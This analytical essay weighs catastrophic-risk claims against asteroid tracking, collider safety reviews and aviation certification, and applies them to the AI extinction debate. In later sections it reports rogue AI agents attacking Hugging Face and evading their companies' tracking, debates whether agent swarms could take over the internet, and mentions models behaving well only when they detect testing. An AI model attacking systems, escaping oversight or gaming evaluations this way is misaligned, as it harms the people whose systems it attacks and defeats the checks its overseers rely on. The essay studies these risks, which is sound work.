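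On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile first detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that had passed the Earth two days earlier. Centres at NASA, at the European Space Agency (ESA) and in Italy calculated its orbit and found a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. An impact could have severely damaged the region it struck.

Astronomers had decided in advance when they would have to warn people about an asteroid. Borzych (2025) explains in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, that once the chance of impact passed 1%, NASA had to notify other parts of the US government and the International Asteroid Warning Network had to notify other countries.

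| Date | Chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| late December 2024 | about 0.05% | the centres published their first results |
| 21 January 2025 | about 0.5% | NASA and ESA met because the figure was rising |
| 27 January | 1% | all three centres crossed the threshold |
| 29 January | above 1% | the warning network issued its notification |
| 18 February | 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (ESA) | the figure peaked |
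| 20 February | below 1% | large telescopes had narrowed down the orbit |
| 25 February | 0.001% | ESA announced that the asteroid no longer posed a significant risk |

*Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a set of slides by a NASA orbit specialist, records that the three centres compared their methods in January and agreed to cross a 1% probability of impact at the same time. This spared the public a week of contradictory headlines, but it made their agreement on the date weaker evidence than three separate results would have been. The observations came from dozens of telescopes, so no single faulty instrument could have produced the alarm.

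To see why the number rose before it fell, picture a long, thin band in space. It contains every place where the asteroid might be when it crosses the Earth's path in 2032. The Earth is a dot on the band, about 13,000 km wide. If the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on the band, the chance of impact is the share of the band that the Earth covers. New observations make the band shorter. These lengths are invented and the geometry is simplified:

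| Length of the band | Where the Earth is | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300,000 km | on the band | 1% |
| 430,000 km | still on the band | 3% |
| 65,000 km | still on the band | 20% |
| 65,000 km | beyond the end of the band | 0% |

The last two rows are alternatives, and 2024 YR4 followed the lower one. The asteroid's path was the same all along. Richard Moissl, who runs ESA's planetary defence office, told CBS News that the figure rises "even though nothing has truly changed".

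Astronomers can expect their estimate of an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth to rise and still be right not to raise it yet. Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere along a band that includes the Earth, and each new set of observations shortens that band by a tenth. Nine times out of ten the Earth will still be on the band and the estimate will rise by a ninth, and one time out of ten the Earth will be off it and the estimate will drop to zero. A rise is far more likely than a fall, but the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, equals the current estimate. A correct estimate can therefore rise for weeks and then drop to zero.

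Two weeks before the peak, Farnocchia had explained that he expected the probability to drop below 0.1%, but that his simulations showed it could first climb above 20%. He also noted that an asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once every 5,000 years, so one with a 1% chance of impact should turn up about once every 50 years. If that is right, about 99 out of 100 such alerts will end in a miss. A miss is therefore the expected result of a 1% alert and doesn't show that the alert was a mistake.

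It is harder to tell whether the public understood it this way. Richard Binzel, who invented the Torino scale that astronomers use to rate such threats, told Live Science, in *'Just the tip of the iceberg'*, that the official description of the asteroid's level had predicted this outcome from the start. But Carson Fuls, who directs a telescope survey in Arizona, complained that it is easy to scare people and hard to "un-scare" them. Karl (2023), in *Debunking the Panic Myth and What It Means for NEO Communication Strategies*, had found that people in past disasters mostly didn't panic when they received warnings. However, people can stay calm and still conclude that astronomers raise false alarms. The next alert will be a better test, and alerts should become more common, because Borzych expects two new observatories to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current ones do.

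The astronomers weren't completely open either. Patrick Michel, who leads ESA's Hera mission to study how to deflect asteroids, told Scientific American that a mission to stop 2024 YR4 would have left no room for error (*A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*). "This is effectively something we didn't really say to the public," he said, explaining that they were pretty sure the risk would go away. It did, but they couldn't be certain of that when the estimated chance of impact was 3%, and the public would probably have wanted to know how good the backup plan was.

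AI companies and governments could copy the threshold by agreeing now which test results would oblige a company to notify a government, and which would oblige that government to tell others. Nobody would then have to decide under pressure whether to report an alarming result. Forecasters could also follow Farnocchia and say in advance how far their estimates might move.

Astronomers all use the same law of gravity, so each good observation of an asteroid rules out some orbits for everyone. The estimated probability of impact can rise at first and then collapse as observations accumulate. Years of AI progress haven't narrowed the range of experts' estimates of extinction in the same way, because the experts disagree about what the progress means. It would therefore be a mistake to expect a rising p(doom) to collapse too, or to dismiss the rise as a normal phase.

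### Whether a collider could destroy the Earth

Unlike an asteroid impact, a particle collider experiment happens only if physicists decide to run it. Colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State, or the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallows the Earth. Others feared "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touches into more of itself.

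The physicists' main argument was that nature has already run the experiment. Particles from space, called cosmic rays, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon is still there. But Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe how this simple argument needed repairs:

1. Anything a cosmic ray creates on the Moon flies off at great speed, while two beams that meet head-on can leave something slow behind, which has more time to do damage. In 1999 physicists dealt with this in a calculation of about 30 steps. They put the risk from strange matter at RHIC below two in a billion per year.
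2. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived. Our own survival would therefore look the same to us whether such disasters are common or rare. They corrected for this and got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

The corrected risk estimate was lower than the original, but by then RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of a flawed argument.

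In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth. First, several theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once. Second, a black hole that didn't evaporate could be dangerous when made by a collider, yet harmless when made by cosmic rays, only if it quickly lost its electric charge, and current physics suggests that it couldn't. Third, even if it could lose its charge, either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or black holes like it would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". They published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Mangano mentioned one of less than 10⁻⁴⁰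 at an Oxford conference, which is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1.

Ord and colleagues object that such a number is only as good as the argument behind it. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound, but people want to know the probability of a catastrophe. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the two are related as follows:

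P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. In their example a report puts the risk at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). The argument looks solid, so the reader gives it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, she thinks, a catastrophe is unlikely, say 1 in 1,000 again:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001

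The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the total would still be one in a million if the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰.

Assuming a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially harsh. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. The other 1 in 1,000, the chance of disaster if there is a flaw, has much less support. A mistake in a bridge's safety calculation doesn't usually mean that the bridge will fall down, and nobody knows how likely a collider would be to destroy the Earth if the physicists had made a mistake. Ord and colleagues admit this and use the number only as an illustration, but their result depends on it. If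 the reader chose one in a billion instead, the report's figure would hardly change.

They also answer two other objections. The first is that their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as risky. The second is that their own paper may be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that the paper is flawed and readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

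Ord and colleagues wanted more analysis before the Large Hadron Collider ran. The collider went ahead and the Earth survived, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this doesn't show that the risk was low, because anyone alive to observe the outcome would have found the same thing.

In the AI debate, the formula is most useful for correcting extreme estimates. Suppose a company calculates that its new model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that the company's argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in a thousand. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone's argument implies a 99.9% chance of doom, but they admit a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and would put the risk at 10% in that case. Their overall estimate should be about 91%. Someone who claims that the risk is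 "literally zero" can at best justify saying that it is zero if they have made no mistakes.

Correcting an estimate like Hinton's 10 to 20% for possible errors in the reasoning makes little difference unless the reasoning is very unreliable. The correction may also be unnecessary, because a forecaster who has already allowed for being wrong shouldn't do so again. The IPCC, for example, had already made this allowance when it claimed less certainty about human-caused warming than its statistics implied.

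The physicists could point to the Moon, which has survived billions of years of natural particle collisions. AI has no comparable evidence because, as far as anyone knows, nature has never produced a superintelligence. The three lines of defence are easier to imitate. A company could build a safety argument in which the second part still holds if the first fails. It would have to show that no single flaw, such as a model behaving well only when it detects a test, could defeat every part at once.

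### One in a billion per flight hour

Colliders have no agreed limit on acceptable risk, but passenger aircraft do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sets out how manufacturers can show that they meet it in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The worse a failure would be, the rarer it has to be:

| Failure | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
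|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that aircraft had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. They decided that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one per 10 million flight hours. Adding up the risk from every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed there were at most 100 catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share of the limit, which comes to one per billion flight hours.

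The 100 was an assumption made for convenience, but the FAA doesn't rely on the one-in-a-billion threshold alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. Even if a manufacturer calculates a probability below one in a billion, it hasn't met the standard if experience suggests that the failure can happen. It also has to justify its assumptions and data. Above all, the FAA can keep an aircraft on the ground without proving that it is dangerous, because the manufacturer has to show that it is safe.

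After Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the company's future planes have a 10% chance of leading to disaster, and that nobody at Boeing has worked out how to prevent it.

The comparison exaggerates in one way, because a passenger will think of a single flight, while Hubinger's figure covers ten years. Under the Concorde limit of 1 in 10 million per hour for all system failures together, someone who spent ten years in the air without landing would face a risk of just under 1%. Hubinger's 10% is roughly 12 times the limit, which is bad but much less extreme than a plane that crashes on every tenth flight. However, that limit is for accidents that kill one planeload of people. The FAA divides the permitted probability by 100 for each step up in severity, and its scale stops at the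 loss of an aircraft. One more step, for an accident that kills everyone on Earth, would put Hubinger's figure more than a thousand times over the limit.

All of this takes the 10% at face value, which an aviation regulator wouldn't do. Engineers can work out how often a pump fails because they have tested pumps. Hubinger has no such data, so the FAA would not accept his number as evidence of danger, or Jensen Huang's 0% as evidence of safety. But it could refuse the certificate without either figure, because a manufacturer that doesn't know how to make its aircraft safe can't show that it is safe. The comparison is therefore strongest where it relies on Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and it would still hold if his 10% were far too high.

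Philosopher Huw Price would apply aviation's standards more directly. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he estimates that commercial flights have about one serious accident per 10 million, and suggests this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. He infers that anyone who wants to set the danger aside has to meet a much higher standard of proof than those who raise it. It isn't clear how anyone could show that the risk from AI is that low. Such a low accident rate can be measured in aviation because there are about 100,000 flights a day, but a company that builds the first superintelligence would have no earlier ones to count.

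Price also shows what can happen when the people who warn have to prove their case. On the eve of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals argued for a delay because they feared the seals would fail in the cold. A NASA official said he was "appalled", the company's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven people on board died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle flights were lost, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

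Those engineers had designed the part that failed, and knew how it behaved far better than anyone knows how a superintelligence would behave. AI companies also don't need anything like an aircraft certificate before they train a more capable model. Putting the burden of proof on the builders would sacrifice little in the case of mirror life. Airline passengers also lose little when a regulator grounds a new aircraft, because they can take an older one. A halt to advanced AI might delay treatments for diseases that have none, so a government would need to weigh that loss before copying the rule.

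For some of the equipment used to evacuate an aircraft cabin, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests rather than a failure probability, because emergencies vary too much for anyone to calculate one. A government could regulate AI the same way, for instance by requiring a reliable way to shut a model down, without first deciding whether the chance of extinction is 10% or one in a million.

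## Whether the standards are applied evenly

Nobody asks every participant in the public debate about AI the same questions, as an aviation regulator does with manufacturers, and people on every side complain that their opponents are treated more leniently. In the media column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) finds that the coverage leaves readers uncomfortably short on answers.

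### Insiders and "outside experts"

The science writer Ball (2026) writes in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that nobody seems curious about how Evan Hubinger arrived at his 10% figure. Ball also notes that when CNN asked Jacob Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the recent hack by OpenAI's agents, an answer that required no inside knowledge. Senator Sanders told *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves say such things.

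The linguist Emily Bender objects, in Prospect, to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and wants the debate to include many other kinds of expertise. Alex Hanna, her co-host on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, thinks the alarm among researchers like Hinton and Bengio reflects what people deep in AI research have been thinking about, rather than the work of people who evaluate "the actual harms".

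Insiders deserve to be believed about what their own companies are doing, but that doesn't make them authorities on how governments would react to a dangerous AI.

Several studies have counted whom journalists quote. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that nearly 60% of the articles in that 2018 study centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

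The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* examines which AI scholars appear in the news and recommends that journalists include a wider set of prominent academics. More and more academic AI researchers have ties to companies, and it is unclear how those ties affect what they say in public.

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, studied New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. The articles called industry staff "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". They typically presented people from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians, whatever those people had said.

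These counts don't show that journalists believe the wrong people, since journalists covering a new product will naturally quote the company that makes it. The label "outside expert" is harder to justify because it implies that the real experts work for companies.

The studies also don't distinguish between industry insiders who warn about AI and those who promote it. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies that found coverage of AI was mostly positive and framed in economic terms. So if journalists defer to the industry, they have probably helped the promoters more than those who warn, at least before September 2026.

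### Isolated demands for rigour

In a 2014 essay, Scott Alexander described "isolated demands for rigor", in which someone holds an opponent's claim to a strict standard they don't apply elsewhere. One of his examples was a philosopher who teaches that nobody can step into the same river twice but wouldn't accept that reasoning from a man who stole his ox.

People who warn about AI can complain of uneven standards when critics demand numbers and a track record from them, then dismiss the danger without offering either. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and a Washington Post article a week later that called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". Neither phrase indicates how small the risk is supposed to be, and "hypothetical" describes the risk of any event that has not happened before.

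But some people who warn about AI risk also escape the demand. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, as saying it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody has a scale for measuring progress towards a takeover, so the 50% is even harder to check than Hubinger's 10%. The word "deniers" is also too strong. The summer's incidents are good evidence that companies can lose track of their agents, and anyone who said this couldn't happen was wrong. But the incidents are much weaker evidence that such agents will one day kill everyone, which is what most of the sceptics doubt.

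Some sceptics have done the analysis that warners ask for. Michael Vermeer, a RAND researcher who calls extinction forecasts prophecies, and his colleagues examined three possible routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times, they concluded that all three need human action and that even then "an actor would need to overcome significant constraints", though they acknowledged that extinction "cannot be ruled out". An opponent can look for a constraint that they overestimated or for a fourth route, but can't test a sceptic's argument this way if it only calls the risk "hypothetical".

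Some difference in treatment is fair. As with Pinker, a critic needs to give readers an upper limit on the risk only if he says it is small.

### Who gains from a warning, and who from a reassurance

Two days after Coxon resigned, Elon Musk called the uproar a psychological operation that somebody had been preparing for a long time. On 14 September Vice President JD Vance said he found it a little strange that so many leading AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and compared it to a Trojan horse. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a similar charge in 2023, accusing large technology companies of stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with AI that anyone can download.

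Alexander replied in October 2026 to three versions of this suspicion: that the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, that they want to distract people from present harms, and that they want rules only large companies can afford to follow, which critics call regulatory capture. He thinks all three are clearly false.

His best evidence concerns dates. In October 2013, Dario Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a conversation that runs to 62 pages. He had no job in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI companies could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president,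 Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

Alexander also points to people whose warnings cost them money. Besides Coxon, he names Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He also cites the alarm among respondents to AI Impacts' 2024 survey, who were mostly academics.

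This is enough to reject the idea that the companies invented the fear to sell their products. Alexander goes too far when he adds that people inside the companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside. The survey can't show that, because it probably included too few employees of the leading companies.

Regulatory capture is harder to rule out, because it doesn't require anyone to lie. Amodei may have feared superintelligence since 2013 and still prefer rules that his competitors can't afford. Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, says governments should act while there are only a few important companies, because it's easier to set up a system that prevents accidents then. This is a sensible argument about safety, but a company that wanted to stop new competitors would make the same argument.

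Yoshua Bengio doesn't believe there is a lobbying plan. According to udn, he argues that companies about to go public, at valuations that may reach trillions of dollars, have no interest in slowing down. This is a good reason to doubt that they would want to slow down alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would want everyone to slow down together, because the leading companies would then keep their lead. Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish copy of a Fox News column, reports that some critics suspect the leading companies of wanting that.

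People can examine a proposed rule without knowing anyone's motives by asking who would bear the burden. A limit on training the largest models would burden Anthropic and OpenAI the most. A licence that every developer has to buy would be a small expense for those companies but might ruin a start-up.

Anthropic's draft share prospectus is weak evidence of either good or bad motives. The Los Angeles Times notes that a leaked copy included a warning that the company's work could pose "existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to keep investors from later suing them for hiding one, so the warning is unlikely to be advertising. But the company also gives up little by including it, and the warning doesn't show how likely the company thinks the danger is.

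Most of the people who question the motives of those who warn about AI risk have financial interests of their own. Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, who told the two companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was purely altruistic, invests in technology. Ng invests in AI start-ups. Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic among AI's pioneers, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion, and Jensen Huang sells the chips that the whole industry uses. Anyone who attributes Amodei's alarm to money has at least as much reason to attribute Huang's calm to it.

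Ball thinks the warnings might work as salesmanship whatever the warners intend, but he believes that Coxon and Hubinger both acted in good faith. Someone can therefore find the warnings badly supported without accusing anyone of lying.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

A warning might distract people even if it is sincere, so whether it distracts can be tested separately from whether it is sincere. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. In Prospect, the science policy researcher Jack Stilgoe warns that governments that build their rules around "a future fantasy" will give up on governing the technology that exists.

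*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and questions several of them. One step is that talk of extinction brings more hype and investment to AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, that wouldn't necessarily mean present harms got less attention.

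*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) measured the effect of these narratives on individuals. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some people read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes and, in the second and third experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes would be.

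The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

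This is good evidence that people can worry about two things at once. But participants read five headlines in one sitting, while in September 2026 the public saw weeks of them. Senate committees also have limited time, even if voters can worry about any number of risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Finding out would require comparing what legislators and funders did before and after such a wave of warnings.

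### Cures and the race with China

Ball says the problem "cuts both ways", because journalists are just as badly equipped to handle promises. His example is Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. A 2018 Reuters Institute study found that British outlets often amplified "self-interested assertions of AI's value and potential".

In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, Marcus attacks Amodei for suggesting that human lifespan might double within ten years. He writes that AI can help find candidate drugs, but people still have to test them. He also offered to bet a million dollars against Amodei's claim that AI would be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most sciences, and says Amodei never replied. Marcus has a strong case on lifespan, since clinical trials take years and nobody can show within ten years that people now live to 160. But he calls the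 chance "zero", and he would be right to object to the same certainty from a doomsayer who claimed 100%.

Governments make large claims about China with even less support. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that nothing else will matter if China wins in AI and leaves the United States far behind. When asked whether AI worried him, President Trump named only the possibility of not winning. Amodei also calls a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world.

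Officials use this claim as a reason not to slow down, so a mistake could be very harmful if the people warning about AI risk are right. Yet Bessent doesn't define winning or say how far behind is too far. He also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it. If Hubinger is right that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, winning the race would not help the winner.

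### The Guardian's examination

In September 2026 the Guardian paired six statements from different sides of the debate with responses. Moskovsky Komsomolets, a Russian newspaper, describes part of the exercise in detail, and udn covers five of the statements.

According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Amodei wrote on 12 September that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, "could" seize control of the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

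Marcus told the Guardian that people should neither ignore Amodei's concern nor take it at face value. He called the idea that the whole internet is vulnerable absurd, and couldn't see how it would happen without gross negligence by the developers. Much of the internet runs on equipment owned by Cloudflare, Google and Amazon, and he doubted that anyone could seize or disable one of them for long without a state's help. He also cited a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that Anthropic's Mythos model can break into only small, weakly defended systems on its own.

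The finding about Mythos doesn't rebut Amodei, who was writing about what a swarm might do in six to twelve months. Marcus's point about the internet's infrastructure is stronger, and other specialists supported it. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told the Guardian that networks of hijacked computers struggle to spread because the internet is so varied, and that traffic is rerouted around damage. John Thickstun of Cornell University adds, in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, that the agents would need to obtain an enormous amount of computing power. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS that an attack doesn't have to reach the whole internet to be a disaster.

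Amodei's claim about the entire internet is therefore poorly supported, but a smaller version, about a very damaging attack on part of the internet, is reasonable. Because he said "could", the lack of a takeover by September 2027 wouldn't prove him wrong. Repeating the AI Security Institute's assessment then would be a fairer test. He was wrong if the best models still succeed only against small and weakly defended systems.

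The Guardian did not test all the statements in the same way, though its approach is better than asking only one side for proof. Heidy Khlaaf wanted evidence for Hubinger's 10%. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, had said that superintelligence could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons or more so. The Guardian included support for him from the philosopher Toby Ord and a reminder that superintelligence doesn't exist and may never exist. In udn's account, the objection to the China claim is mainly about motive. A former Hugging Face engineer suspects that Amodei wants to hold back cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. That may be true, but nobody in that account asks how likely China is to pull ahead or what would happen if it did.

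Specific claims are easier to check quickly. After computer failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the FAA in November, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed contact suspected superintelligence was the cause. IBTimes UK reports ordinary causes for three of the failures: a network-capacity problem at Microsoft, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and the installation of a router at the FAA.

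### Five cases and the same five questions

| Case | Event and date | Basis that others can check | Record | What would change the view | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | extinction, no date | none given | none mentioned | not stated | job titles listed |
| Hubinger's post | all humans die, within ten years | none given for the 10% | none mentioned | not stated | employer known |
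| AI 2027 | dated steps to superintelligence, two endings | published code | earlier forecasts, later graded | faster or slower progress moves the dates | Kokotajlo's past at OpenAI known |
| Pinker | "preposterous", no figure or date | published arguments | admits he underestimated language models | not stated | known for books on human progress |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | no figure for extinction, some dated predictions about AI | published arguments and calculations | say that nobody has one for extinction | AI that rapidly improves itself would count against them | Narayanan advises a forecasting panel |

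The table supports Ball's complaint. Hubinger's 10% has no published basis, but Hinton called it "not unreasonable" on television and a former minister cited Hubinger when he called for a treaty. An unknown blogger who posted the same sentence would not have had that effect. AI 2027 published far more of its reasoning, which at least allowed a critic to find its mistakes.

The complaint about isolated demands for rigour is half right. Pinker gives no upper limit for the risk and names nothing that would change his mind. But Narayanan and Kapoor answer more of the questions than Hubinger does, and the 2023 statement has no probability either. The gaps don't depend on whether a text warns of the risk or doubts it. The two shortest texts, one from a coalition and one from a single researcher, leave the most out, although Pinker's 52-minute essay also leaves questions unanswered.

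The last column does little to separate the good cases from the bad ones, because a reader can find out the main interests in all five and those interests don't show who is right. None of the five is a company's reassurance, so the table can't show whether such reassurances are judged less strictly, but the same questions apply to them. Huang's estimate of 0% by 2030 has a clear event and a date, but no published basis or track record behind it. Because the estimate is exactly zero, it also leaves no room for new evidence. Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips.

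Promises do a little better when they have a deadline. In about ten years, anyone will be able to check whether Hassabis was right about the end of disease. Bessent's claim about China would fill only the last column, because his government role is well known.
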